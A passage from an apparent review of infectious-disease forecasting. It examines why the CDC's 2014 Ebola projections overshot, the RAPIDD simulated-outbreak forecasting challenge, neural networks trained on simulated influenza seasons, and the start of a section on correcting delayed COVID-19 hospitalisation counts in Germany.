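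The team fitted the model by adjusting the shares of patients in each setting, the daily risks and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the curve looked like the reported one. The fitted model gave 1,552 cases in Liberia, against 1,550 reported, but such a close match is weak evidence for a model with so many adjustable numbers. Reports that arrived after the fitting provided a better test. The model was 9% too high for Liberia 11 days ahead and 7% too low for Sierra Leone 16 days ahead.

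For the headline projection, the team assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials. Under those assumptions, the two countries would have about 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. That is a 69-fold rise in 112 days, or one doubling every 18 days. Over such a period, small errors in the doubling time greatly change the projected total. With WHO's estimated doubling time for Liberia, 23.6 days, the 8,000 cases would have grown to about 215,000.

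Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be more appropriate to limit projections to about three months, but the January figure was for a date nearly five months after their last data. They wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as countries carried out their recently announced measures. The CDC said in its press release that the numbers "do not reflect current conditions", as Infection Control Today reported on the day of publication.

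### The correction factor of 2.5

The larger projection, 1.4 million cases, is the 550,000 multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. The multiplier came from a single comparison of hospital beds in use in Liberia on 28 August. The model, fitted to reported cases, gave 143 occupied beds, but experts estimated 320, so some cases must have gone unreported.

The published figures give a ratio of 2.24 rather than 2.5. With the factor at 2.5, the model implies 367 occupied beds, more than the experts estimated. The higher factor adds about 140,000 cases by January, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

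Converting beds to cases also required assumptions about who reached hospital and how long they stayed. Meltzer and colleagues adapted these from an earlier outbreak in Uganda, assuming, for example, that 30% of patients without effective isolation would eventually be admitted, for four days each. If Liberian patients stayed longer, the same number of patients would fill more beds, and the factor would be too high. It could also be too low, because the number of occupied beds understates demand once treatment units are full. By the end of August, according to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), staff at a treatment centre in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, were turning away visibly ill people, who were not in the 320 beds.

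The team applied the same factor to Sierra Leone and held it constant until January, while acknowledging that it could vary by region and change substantially over time. A changing factor would also distort the apparent growth rate. If surveillance improved over the summer, reported cases would have grown faster than infections, and a model fitted to them would have overestimated future growth. Overwhelmed laboratories and clinics would have had the opposite effect.

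### The size of the gap

*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives a final count of 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths across the three countries. This case count is not directly comparable with the projection of 1.4 million that commentators often cite alongside it, because the projection estimated total cases, including unreported ones, in only two of the countries.

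Liberia and Sierra Leone reported 24,799 cases in the whole epidemic, including some people who fell ill after 20 January. The projection of 550,000 reported cases by that date was therefore at least 22 times too high. If surveillance missed three in five cases throughout, the true total was about 62,000, and the corrected projection of 1.4 million was too high by about the same ratio. The correction for underreporting made the headline figure more alarming but explains very little of the 22-fold gap, which arose because the projected growth did not continue.

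### Why growth did not continue

The projections were too high partly because they assumed no further intervention. Governments and aid groups in fact opened treatment units and community care centres and organised safe burials. Fast control limited Nigeria to 20 cases, even though the virus reached Lagos, a city of about 20 million, and Port Harcourt. The WHO Ebola Response Team concluded that the speed of rigorous control measures seemed to determine how large an outbreak became.

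The headline scenario also excluded changes in behaviour that people made without waiting for outside help. Where treatment beds were scarce, some communities asked for tents and cooking utensils so that sick people could isolate near home, according to CIDRAP's *WHO looks back on year-long Ebola battle*.

Ignoring clustering, by contrast, is a fault in the model itself. In EbolaResponse, as in the SIR equations, each new case infects as many people as the last one until a large share of the country has had the disease. In reality, someone ill at home exposes the same few relatives every day. Once those relatives have been infected, the virus has few people left to infect in that household, even though almost everyone else in the country is still susceptible. Chowell and colleagues cite evidence that more than 70% of transmission took place within families or extended families.

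The result is growth that is slower than exponential. A simple way to describe it is the generalised growth model, in which C is the cumulative number of cases:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC^{p}$$

Growth is exponential when p is 1. When p is between 0 and 1, cases keep rising but the doubling time lengthens. Suppose, as an invented example, that two outbreaks each have 100 cases so far and five new ones a day, but p is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

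| Days ahead | Cases if p = 1 | Cases if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 201 | 182 |
| 28 | 406 | 289 |
| 56 | 1,640 | 576 |
| 112 | 27,000 | 1,440 |

After two weeks the difference is about 10%, which noise in early counts could easily hide. After 112 days, the interval between the CDC's September and January figures, the difference is 19-fold. Slow growth of this kind could therefore have produced an error as large as the real one even without any intervention, though the example does not show that it did.

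National case counts hid the slowing of local outbreaks. These outbreaks started at different times, and their combined curve can look exponential even when each one slows after a few generations of transmission. WHO's database of district counts became public only in November 2014, after the main surge. Earlier hints came from researchers in Texas and at Yale, who estimated how clustered transmission was by combining virus sequences with case counts that Sierra Leone's health ministry posted on Facebook, as *CDC Grand Rounds* describes.

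It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the gap. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to both clustering and changes in behaviour, and case counts alone are not enough to separate the two.

Modellers also had to take much of their information about the disease from earlier outbreaks. Helleringer, Grépin and Noymer (2015), in a letter about the WHO paper, complained that models relied on outdated data from much smaller Central African outbreaks, and asked WHO to release its patient records. The CDC, for example, used a mean incubation period of about six days, while WHO's team measured 11.4 days in West Africa. The difference had little effect on the CDC's case projection, because the modellers had tuned transmission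 to match the observed growth. But a longer gap between generations of infection implies a higher Re for the same growth, and so a larger share of patients to isolate.

### Other models erred in the same direction

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published studies. Twenty-two of the models projected case totals assuming the response would not change, and 18 of those overestimated the total.

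After allowing for other differences between the models, forecast errors rose by about 29% for each extra week ahead, which compounds to a 13-fold increase over ten weeks. Errors were about 90% smaller in models with "dampening", such as a term that slows growth over time or contacts that vary from place to place. This is good evidence that unchecked exponential growth was a poor assumption for Ebola, but weaker evidence that the dampened models had the right mechanism. Any dampening improves forecasts of an epidemic that slows, whatever the modeller's reason for including it, and would make them worse if the epidemic were about to speed up.

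Chretien and colleagues also found that intervals for R0 estimates were about 85% narrower when modellers fitted to cumulative totals instead of new cases per week. Each cumulative total includes all earlier cases, so an error in one week carries into every later point. A fitting method that treats the points as independent uses the same information repeatedly and produces intervals that are too narrow. EbolaResponse was one of the models fitted to cumulative totals, and its headline projection had no interval.

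### Weekly forecasts for Sierra Leone's Western Area

Forecasts a few weeks ahead are a fairer test of a model, because less can change in that time. Western Area, which includes Sierra Leone's capital, Freetown, had one of the largest outbreaks in the region. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine forecast cases there every week, and the team's model informed planning for beds. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) later scored these forecasts in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*.

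The model was compartmental, with an extra state for the incubation period. Its transmission rate could drift randomly from day to day, so the fitted curve could follow changes with no recorded cause. The team made forecasts by running the fitted model forward. Funk and colleagues compared 16 ways of doing this, such as holding the last transmission rate fixed or letting it keep drifting.

To test calibration, Funk and colleagues recorded the probability that each forecast had given to a count at or below the one that occurred. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers then tested whether the spread was even, taking a p-value of at least 0.1 as no evidence of miscalibration and one of 0.01 or less as good evidence of it. Bias runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean the forecasts were too high.

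| Weeks ahead | Calibration p-value, best version | Calibration p-value, published version | Bias, best version | Average error, best version (cases a week) | Average error, assuming no change in weekly cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 42 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 65 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 0.30 | 93 | 71 |

The best version's calibration was acceptable at one and two weeks, doubtful at three and clearly poor at four. The version the team published during the epidemic showed signs of miscalibration even at one week. Funk and colleagues say they would have noticed this and switched versions if they had scored their forecasts during the epidemic, since the ranking of the versions hardly changed after the first weeks. The two-week result is only modest evidence of good calibration, because it rests on 23 forecasts from one place, and a test with so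 few forecasts can miss moderate miscalibration.

For forecasts two or more weeks ahead, assuming that weekly cases would stay the same gave a smaller average error than the best version of the model. But this baseline was badly calibrated because its ranges were much too narrow. A hospital manager estimating the chance of running out of beds needs calibrated ranges, so the model would have been more useful for forecasts up to two weeks ahead.

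The upward bias has the same cause as the CDC's error. The best version of the model held transmission at its latest value, but transmission kept falling. The estimated reproduction number dropped from 2.9 in August to 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.3 at the end of the outbreak. The resulting error was tolerable for some purposes at three weeks but very large at five months. The same model had also overestimated cases in a simulated Ebola outbreak.

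### Did the projection prevent its own outcome?

In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (2016), the CDC modellers Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues defended their original figures as a worst case that the international community had acted to prevent. If so, the projection was wrong because people believed it and acted on it. Aid for the response grew from about $155 million in mid-September 2014 to $2.2 billion by March 2015, nearly half of it from the United States.

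Critics objected to the CDC estimate at the time. In LSHTM's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014), Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the Ebola virus, said that nobody should assume the collective effort would have no impact, and that this was "not a useful estimate". Adam Kucharski, a modeller at the same school and later a member of Funk's team, said that a single number could not convey so much uncertainty. The following year, Akst reported in *The Scientist* on an analysis that attributed the gap between projections and outcome to the forecasting methods as well as the successful intervention.

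The defence holds only if the projection led officials to commit more aid or to commit it sooner. Chowell and colleagues think that dire early estimates likely prompted the international response. But the United Nations set up its Ebola mission on 18 September, before the CDC published its paper, and the paper mentions recent commitments by the US government, so publication cannot have caused those decisions. The CDC was using models in early September, so officials may have seen the results before publication. According to the 2016 account, the CDC's leaders relied on the models along with "other factors". Dated records of what officials planned before and after seeing the estimates would show how much the projection changed their plans.

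The defence also depends on the claim that cases would have come near 550,000 without the extra aid. Evidence that growth was slowing before that aid counts against this. WHO's doubling times had lengthened from 13 to 30 days in Sierra Leone by the end of August, and from 16 to 24 days in Liberia, although the two Liberian periods overlap. In Sierra Leone's Western Area, the central estimate of the reproduction number more than halved between August and early November. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that the country's cases exceeded its bed capacity during those months and that additional beds arrived in December. The fall in transmission therefore began before the main increase in beds.

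None of this is conclusive. The 90% intervals for Western Area were 1.2 to 6.9 in August and 0.4 to 3.7 in November, so they overlap heavily. Overwhelmed clinics may have made reported growth look slower than it was. Guinea's doubling time had shortened slightly. In Liberia, *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (Fisman, Khoo and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of slowing in data up to late August. By the end of October, *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) had found some evidence of it, but even in November *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) reported that different models gave different answers. Even with slower growth, Re above 1 would have meant many more cases without further control.

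The CDC estimated that isolation and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. Those people would have infected others, so the eventual benefit was larger. But any such estimate depends on a model of how the epidemic would have grown without intervention, and a model that overestimates that growth will also overestimate the number of cases prevented.

A better test is to run the original model with the isolation that actually took place. The CDC estimated that about 20% of patients were in treatment units during those weeks and 35% were in community care or equivalent settings. With those shares, the risks in EbolaResponse give an Re of about 0.9, so cases should have begun to fall. Nyenswah and colleagues documented a fall around the capital. This supports the modeled effect of isolation, provided that the shares came from counting patients and not from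 fitting the model to the falling curve.

The team also underestimated the speed of the response. In its scenario for an expansion of treatment units starting on 23 September, new cases in Liberia peaked at 1,335 a day. At that rate, the country would have reported its eventual total in eight days. In the scenario, the share of patients in treatment units rose slowly and the share in safer community settings stayed at 8%. The CDC later estimated the share in those community settings at 35%. Much of the isolation that slowed the epidemic therefore happened outside the treatment units that the projection was meant to justify expanding.

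## Simulated outbreaks as tests and training data, 2015–2019

Modellers could not tell how much of the error in the 2014 Ebola projections came from their models, because nobody could rerun the West African epidemic without the international response. Comparing the models was also difficult, because research groups had made their forecasts on different dates, from different data and for different areas. Chretien and colleagues noted that even studies estimating R0 from the same sources at about the same time got varied results. They wrote that, ideally, someone would run the models in a common testing environment.

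Whoever runs a simulated outbreak knows every infection, including the ones missing from the reports that forecasters see. Modellers had already tested forecasts on simulated outbreaks on a small scale. Nsoesie, Beckman and colleagues (2013), in *A Simulation Optimization Approach to Epidemic Forecasting*, added noise to the daily counts of simulated epidemics and tried to predict when each would peak. Another reason to use simulations, given in *in silico Surveillance* (2013), is that real outbreak records are short and each is unique, so they cover only some of the situations a surveillance system may face.

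Forecasting contests were common in meteorology and had recently begun for influenza, dengue and chikungunya, according to *The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge special issue preface* (2018). But Funk and colleagues point out that such contests are hard to set up during an unexpected outbreak, so most cover seasonal diseases. The organisers of the Ebola challenge had to use simulated outbreaks.

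### How the Ebola challenge worked

The contest ran from September to December 2015 under RAPIDD, an infectious disease modelling programme at the US National Institutes of Health. Eight teams from sixteen academic groups and government agencies took part. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

The organisers generated four outbreaks with an agent-based model of Liberia. The model places individuals in households across the country and simulates their contacts, the hospitals, the opening of Ebola treatment units and safe burial teams. Its developers had fitted it to real case counts, and it had matched the spread of the epidemic between counties in Liberia and Guinea well.

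| Simulated outbreak | Data given to the teams | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | Records of individual patients, little noise | Controlled |
| Intermediate | Moderate quality and quantity | Controlled |
| Data-poor | Few data, more noise | Controlled |
| Uncontrolled | Few data, more noise, little information on control measures | Still growing when the simulation ended |

All four outbreaks included treatment units, safe burials and changes in people's behaviour. In the uncontrolled one, these were too weak to stop the epidemic.

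The teams never saw the simulator's full output. *The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge* (Ajelli, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper with the same main title, describes how the organisers built a patient database and a system for releasing data that imitated the way officials had collected and reported cases in West Africa. The data had what the organisers called the "fog of war": reporting was incomplete, records were missing, and some of the written situation reports contained deliberate errors.

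They released each outbreak in five stages, typically two while cases were rising, one near the peak and two during the decline. The teams knew which published model had generated the data and that there would be control measures, but not which ones or when. They could see graphs of the average and range of the forecasts, but not each other's individual forecasts.

At each stage, the teams forecast national cases one to four weeks ahead, the size and timing of the peak, and the final size of the outbreak. They also estimated quantities such as the reproduction number. For each of the 140 targets, they had to give a central estimate and an interquartile range, which should contain the true value half the time.

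### Forecasts one to four weeks ahead

The table gives the average error in weekly cases as a percentage of the true number. The weighted ensemble gave more weight to models that had been accurate at earlier stages. The baseline was a standard statistical model that predicts each week's cases from the previous three weeks.

| Simulated outbreak | Median team | Best team | Simple average of teams | Weighted ensemble | Baseline |
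|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | 24% | 10% | 13% | 9% | 31% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 27% | 39% | 40% | 37% |
| Data-poor | 63% | 36% | 51% | 46% | 124% |
| Uncontrolled | 24% | 15% | 16% | 13% | 35% |
| All four | 40% | 30% | 30% | 27% | 57% |

Among the controlled outbreaks, errors rose as the data got worse. The outbreaks themselves also differed, so the rise can't be attributed to data quality alone. To separate the two effects, Viboud and colleagues suggest that future work give teams the same outbreak with and without noise in the data.

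In a check possible only with a simulation, researchers who did not know the true settings fitted the agent-based model to its own noisy output. Its forecasts were still off by 24% on average. This figure is a rough guide to how much error remains even with the right model. It isn't a strict limit, because the error also depends on choices made in fitting, and these researchers did not use the situation reports.

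The weighted ensemble came close to that figure and beat every team across the four outbreaks combined. But in the intermediate and data-poor outbreaks, at least one team was clearly more accurate, and in the intermediate one even the baseline was slightly better. The organisers also introduced the weighting after the contest had ended. The case for an ensemble is that officials can't know in advance which model will do best.

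Chowell and Luo (2021) later reused the four outbreaks in *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* to compare two ways of calculating an ensemble's uncertainty. Suppose two equally weighted models forecast 80 and 120 cases. One method averages them to 100 and adds only the chance variation expected around 100, a standard deviation of 10. The other picks one of the two models at random for each week. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 22 because it includes the disagreement between the models. The second method often had better coverage and interval scores on simulated data and on real outbreaks of influenza, plague, Zika and COVID-19.

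More complex models were not more accurate. Imperial College London's model had two parameters and was one of the two most accurate overall. A plain logistic growth curve, also with two parameters, was the least accurate. The two leading models used only the recent part of each outbreak, while the logistic curve was fitted to all the data from the first week onward. After the contest, the logistic curve's team added a third parameter that allowed slower-than-exponential growth, and its forecasts improved significantly.

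The third most accurate team used EbolaResponse, the CDC model that had projected 1.4 million cases. This result is consistent with the small errors in the model's 11-day and 16-day forecasts in 2014.

Most teams were overconfident. On average, their interquartile ranges contained the true number of weekly cases 38.6% of the time instead of 50%, and coverage for individual teams ranged from 0% to 82.5%.

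### Final size, peaks and a false decline

Policymakers told the organisers that early in an epidemic they most wanted to know its total size, which was also among the hardest things to predict. At the first stage, forecasts of final size were 3.6 to 9 times the true figure (errors of 260% to 800%). By the second stage, just before the peak, forecasts were typically within 20% of the true figure. Early forecasts of the peak were at least as poor as those of final size.

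In the uncontrolled outbreak, infections kept rising, but reported cases dipped around the fourth stage because of noise the organisers added. Most models treated the dip as a fall in transmission and predicted a peak that did not occur during the simulation. The median error in peak timing was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three outbreaks, and every model underestimated the final size. The agent-based model that generated the data also failed to predict the renewed rise in reported cases.

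Such a dip can arise when the share of cases reported falls. If weekly cases rise from 100 to 110 to 121 while that share drops from 70% to 60% to 50%, reported cases fall from 70 to 66 to about 61, and the epidemic seems to be shrinking.

The percentage errors in the table obscure this failure because some of the lowest are for the uncontrolled outbreak. This is probably because its weekly counts stayed high, whereas near the end of a controlled outbreak, an error of a few cases can be a large percentage of the count. A health ministry that judged the models by these percentages might have trusted them when their forecasts wrongly implied that it could close beds.

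### One entry, step by step

*Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The entry was similar to the school's compartmental model for Sierra Leone's Western Area, in which the transmission rate drifts randomly. The model is called "semi-mechanistic" because it combines the known biology of the illness with unexplained changes in transmission.

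Where the organisers supplied patient records, the team took the incubation and infectious periods from them. Otherwise it used values from an earlier outbreak, 6 days for the incubation period and 7.8 days for the infectious period. It assumed that cases took a week on average to be recorded.

The transmission rate β follows a random walk on a logarithmic scale:

$$d\log\beta_t = \sigma\,dW_t$$

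Here dW is a random step and σ sets its typical size. Each day's rate starts from the previous day's, so it changes gradually. If σ were 0.05 per day, for example, β would typically drift by about a quarter in four weeks.

A separate equation describes reporting. If Z people become reportable cases in a week, the number in the records follows a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = pZ, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)Z + p^2Z^2\phi^2$$

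The team set p, the share reported, at 70%. The parameter φ allows that share to vary from week to week. With 100 cases and φ at 0.2, the expected number of reports is 70, give or take about 15.

The team then used Bayesian fitting to find which values of σ, φ, the initial number of infections and the initial reproduction number were consistent with the reports. For each combination of values, the program ran many random trajectories, each week favouring those close to the reported count and dropping those far from it. It used the closeness of the match to estimate how probable the data were under that combination, and accepted or rejected the combination based on this estimate. After 10,000 rounds, the accepted combinations represented the remaining uncertainty. One fit took 5 to 20 minutes.

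To forecast, the team drew 10,000 samples from the results, each with its own latest value of β. For each sample, the team held β at that value, simulated a year ahead and applied the reporting equation.

Funk and colleagues checked the county forecasts for the data-rich outbreak. At short horizons, the 50% intervals contained 50% to 60% of the later counts, so they were slightly too wide. At ten weeks they contained over 70%. Fewer than 40% of counts at that horizon were above the median forecast, so the model tended to overestimate cases. It did worst just before a county's peak, during a new rise in cases after a decline, and where there were very few cases.

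The main weakness was relying on the latest value of β. A newly infected person takes about six days to fall ill and another week to appear in the records, so the data contain almost no information about transmission in the last 13 days. The final value of β is therefore largely a random guess, which the forecast extends into the future. Funk and colleagues suggest averaging β over the last few points, as they did in some of their forecasts during the real epidemic.

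In the national comparison, this entry's average error was more than double that of six of the eight teams, and its interquartile ranges were the widest. But it was one of the two best-calibrated entries, because those ranges contained the true value about as often as they should.

### Training neural networks on simulated influenza

A simulator can also supply examples for a neural network, a program that adjusts its weights until its outputs match the examples. Networks need many examples, but influenza has only one season a year. A network that forecasts by county may have no real data to learn from, because the CDC published influenza counts only by region and state.

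In *DEFSI*, Wang, Chen and Marathe (2019) trained a neural network on simulated seasons, in which every county's infections are known, and used it to forecast county cases from state data. *TDEFSI* (Wang, Chen and Marathe, 2020) is a fuller version with more tests.

The researchers first worked out plausible settings for the simulator. For each past season in a state and its neighbours, they scaled up the reported cases to allow for those that surveillance missed, then searched for the transmission probability that reproduced the resulting share of people infected. They also collected initial case numbers and vaccination schedules from past seasons.

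They then drew settings from these ranges and ran EpiFast, an agent-based simulator in which influenza spreads through a synthetic network of a state's residents. The chance that one person infects another depends on how long they are in contact. The researchers simulated 1,000 seasons per state, each with weekly case counts for the state and all its counties, and used 800 of them for training.

The network has two branches. One takes the state's last 52 weekly counts, and the other takes the counts for the same week in the past five seasons. Together they produce next week's forecast for the state, ŷ, and for each county C, ŷ^C. For each week, training minimises

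$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2 + \mu\,\Big|\hat y-\sum_C \hat y^{C}\Big| + \lambda\,\delta$$

where z contains the simulated state and county counts and ẑ the forecasts of them. The second term penalises county forecasts that don't add up to the state forecast, and δ penalises negative ones. For later weeks, the program feeds its own state forecast back in as if it were data.

Although the network trained only on simulated seasons, Wang and colleagues tested it on real ones, 2016–17 and 2017–18, in Virginia and New Jersey. Only New Jersey had county records. The baselines were:

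- SARIMA, a statistical model of seasonal patterns.
- ARGO, which adds Google searches.
- A similar kind of network (LSTM) trained on real state data, and a version of it that uses weather data.
- EpiFast itself, fitted directly to the current season.

Every method except EpiFast forecast the state total and divided it among counties by population. The table shows root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, averaged over New Jersey's 21 counties.

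| Method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 30.6 | 38.0 | 48.6 | 58.9 | 67.7 |
| ARGO | 33.7 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 57.4 |
| Network trained on real data | 33.8 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 68.3 |
| The same with weather data | 36.7 | 45.3 | 39.5 | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| EpiFast, fitted directly | 34.3 | 36.7 | 40.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 |
| TDEFSI without past seasons | 33.1 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
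| TDEFSI | 35.2 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 46.0 |

SARIMA was the most accurate model one week ahead, and TDEFSI was worse than most of the baselines. From two weeks on, TDEFSI had the smallest error, and at five weeks its error was 15% below EpiFast's. TDEFSI's error was unexpectedly larger at one week than at two or three, which is a reason not to give much weight to small differences.

The state results were more mixed. In Virginia, TDEFSI performed about as well as the better baselines. In New Jersey, its error five weeks ahead was 757, against 1,070 for the network trained on real data. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to Virginia's test seasons resembling earlier ones, while New Jersey's 2017–18 season was much larger than any in its records. A network trained only on past seasons had no similar example in its training data, whereas some of the simulated seasons were probably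 closer to the 2017–18 season.

The realism of the simulations also mattered. A network trained on simulations without vaccination generally did worse in both states, and it did worse in every New Jersey county in 2017–18.

These tests cover only two states and two seasons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also used finalised CDC counts, but forecasters have only provisional counts during the season. The researchers illustrated the network's uncertainty with one season in New Jersey, which is too little to establish calibration.

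The version of TDEFSI without past seasons is the relevant one for a new disease, which has no earlier seasons to feed into the second branch. At three to five weeks, this version did slightly worse than fitting EpiFast directly, and its simulator settings still came from years of influenza records. TDEFSI is therefore good evidence that simulations can fill in missing local detail for a familiar disease, but weak evidence about a pandemic in its first weeks. Researchers took up that harder problem with larger neural models in 2025 and 2026.

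### Does success on simulated outbreaks carry over?

A test on simulated data is too easy if the simulator and the forecasting model share a mistake. Suppose infections grow by 0.1 a day and the true infectious period is 10 days, so R0 is 2. An analyst who wrongly assumes five days will estimate 1.5. If the simulator also uses five days, the estimate will match the simulator's R0 and the test won't reveal the error.

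This sort of overlap is common. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2024) simulated infections with a process that matched its own model, then gave the model the same incubation and generation-time distributions that the simulator had used. This is a sensible way to check that a method works as intended, but nobody knows those distributions for certain in a new epidemic. According to *A multi-method study evaluating the inference of compartmental model parameters* (2025), adding noise doesn't solve the problem, because the data still come from a system with the same structure as the model. That study proposes generating the data with an agent-based model instead. An easier check is to give the simulator and the model different assumptions. *Reporting delays* (2024) generated data with one distribution of delays, analysed them with another and got similar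 results.

The Ebola challenge passes this test fairly well, since most teams used models far simpler than the simulator. But transmission tended to fall over time in the simulated outbreaks, to mirror changes in behaviour. Funk and colleagues think this may explain why their forecasts, which assumed no change, were too high. The two leading models allowed the reproduction number to follow a trend, which may have helped them. That can't fully explain their lead, because they also led in the uncontrolled outbreak. Still, a downward trend would make forecasts worse in an epidemic that was speeding up.

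The London School's model allows a rough comparison between simulated and real data. In the simulated counties, it overestimated cases more and more at longer horizons, as it had in Sierra Leone's Western Area, so the simulation exposed a real fault. Its calibration looked better on the simulated data, where the 95% intervals were still reliable at ten weeks, whereas the calibration of the real forecasts was already doubtful at three. The two studies used different measures and slightly different versions of the model, but such a gap would be expected if real outbreaks contain surprises that the simulator leaves out.

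Simulated outbreaks still have an advantage over real ones because the true infections are known. The organisers could look at the infections and see that the dip in the uncontrolled outbreak came from reporting. In a real epidemic, nobody could have proved this at the time, and afterwards people might well have credited the dip to a control measure that later failed.

Another advantage of a simulator is that it can produce the same scenario many times with different chance events, but each of the four outbreaks was a single run. The 20 short-term forecasts used for each row of the error table all follow one epidemic curve, so they are far from 20 independent tests. Viboud and colleagues considered using many runs per scenario but noted that it would mean much more work for the teams.

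## COVID-19, 2020–2022: correcting late and incomplete counts

In the simulated Ebola outbreaks, a dip in reporting led most models to forecast a peak that did not occur. COVID-19 forecasters faced a milder version of this problem every day, because the newest counts are always the least complete. A simulator that starts from too few infections will project too few admissions, even if its transmission rate is right. Fitting the simulator to the newest counts makes the transmission rate wrong too.

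### The reporting triangle

To correct for delays, an analyst needs to know when each event happened and when it was recorded. A table with a row for each day of occurrence and a column for each length of delay is called a reporting triangle, because the reports still to come leave one corner empty.

Suppose hospitals admit 100 patients every day. The records include 40 of each day's patients by the end of that day, 70 after one more day, 90 after two and all 100 after three.

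| Day of admission | Reported same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Known today | Share usually known by now | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days ago | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Two days ago | 40 | 30 | 20 | – | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| Yesterday | 40 | 30 | – | – | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| Today | 40 | – | – | – | 40 | 40% | 100 |

The known counts fall from 100 to 90, 70 and then 40, although actual hospital admissions have not changed. A model that extended this decline would forecast about 5 admissions a day in a week's time.

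Dividing each incomplete count by the share usually known at that point gives the full total of 100. Analysts estimate these shares from earlier days, mostly days with complete records. Insurers use the same approach, called the chain-ladder method, to account for claims that arrive late.

The correction assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If 40% of admissions are usually reported the same day but a holiday cuts that to 30%, a day with 100 admissions produces a count of 30 and an estimate of 30/0.4, or 75. That error is hard to tell from chance. If each admission independently has a 40% chance of same-day reporting, the estimate usually falls between about 76 and 124 on ordinary days. With 1,000 admissions a day, the ordinary range is about 924 to 1,076, and the holiday estimate of 750 is far outside it. In large populations, changes in reporting are therefore a bigger threat to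 a nowcast's accuracy than chance.

### Estimating delays and infections together

Bayesian models estimate the delays and the current number of cases in one step. In the version described in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, the number of people who fall ill on day t and enter the records d days later follows

$$N_{t,d} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_t\, p_{t,d})$$

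where λ is the expected number falling ill that day and p is the probability of a delay of d days. A low count for yesterday could mean few patients (low λ) or slow reports (low p). To separate the two, the model uses past delays, including weekday patterns, and connects λ to transmission. New infections follow

$$I_t \sim \text{Poisson}\Big(R_t \sum_{s} \psi_s I_{t-s}\Big)$$

where R is the effective reproduction number on day t and ψ is the probability that s days separate one infection from the next. The incubation period then converts infections into expected illnesses. Because R can change only gradually from day to day, the model treats a sudden collapse in infections as unlikely and attributes more of a sharp drop to late reports.

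The older approach first fills in the missing reports, then treats the completed counts as data for estimating R. A common version of the first stage assumes that counts stay level unless the reports indicate otherwise. When delays are long, this assumption can bias both the counts and R, and later stages cannot correct the bias. The joint model avoided this bias on simulated outbreaks, and the methods' estimates differed in the same way on Swiss COVID-19 hospital records.

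Forecasters then run many samples from the fit forward, as the London School's team did in the Ebola challenge. Each sample has its own recent infections, delays and latest value of R, so the forecast includes the uncertainty about the present. For example, if today's admissions could be from 76 to 124 and are growing by 5% a day, there will be about 150 to 246 a day in two weeks. A simulator that started every run at 100 would give 198 and leave out that range.

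Forecasters adopted this approach early. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) describes a German model that fed simulated counts back into itself and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The EpiNow2 software (Abbott, Hellewell and colleagues, *Estimate and Forecast Real-Time Infection Dynamics*) combines delay correction, estimates of R and forecasts of cases and admissions.

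### Germany's real-time comparison

In November 2021 Germany tied its COVID-19 restrictions to a hospitalisation rate, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 patients per 100,000 people over seven days. Officials counted each patient under the date a health authority registered the positive test, so a patient admitted two weeks after that date was added to the figure for two weeks earlier. The first figures included 50–60% of the eventual total, rising to about 85% after 14 days. Revisions after 70 days still added more than 3%.

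The thresholds applied to the first reported figure, without correction. That figure was typically more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Saxony. A first figure of 3 therefore typically meant a final rate below 4 in Bremen but above 6 in Saxony, which was past the second threshold.

In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (2023), Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues compared eight models in real time. Six came from academic groups, one from the Robert Koch Institute (Germany's public health agency) and one from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, each model estimated the final hospitalization figures for that day and the previous 28. The researchers registered their scoring plan in advance and treated the data as they stood on 8 August 2022 as final.

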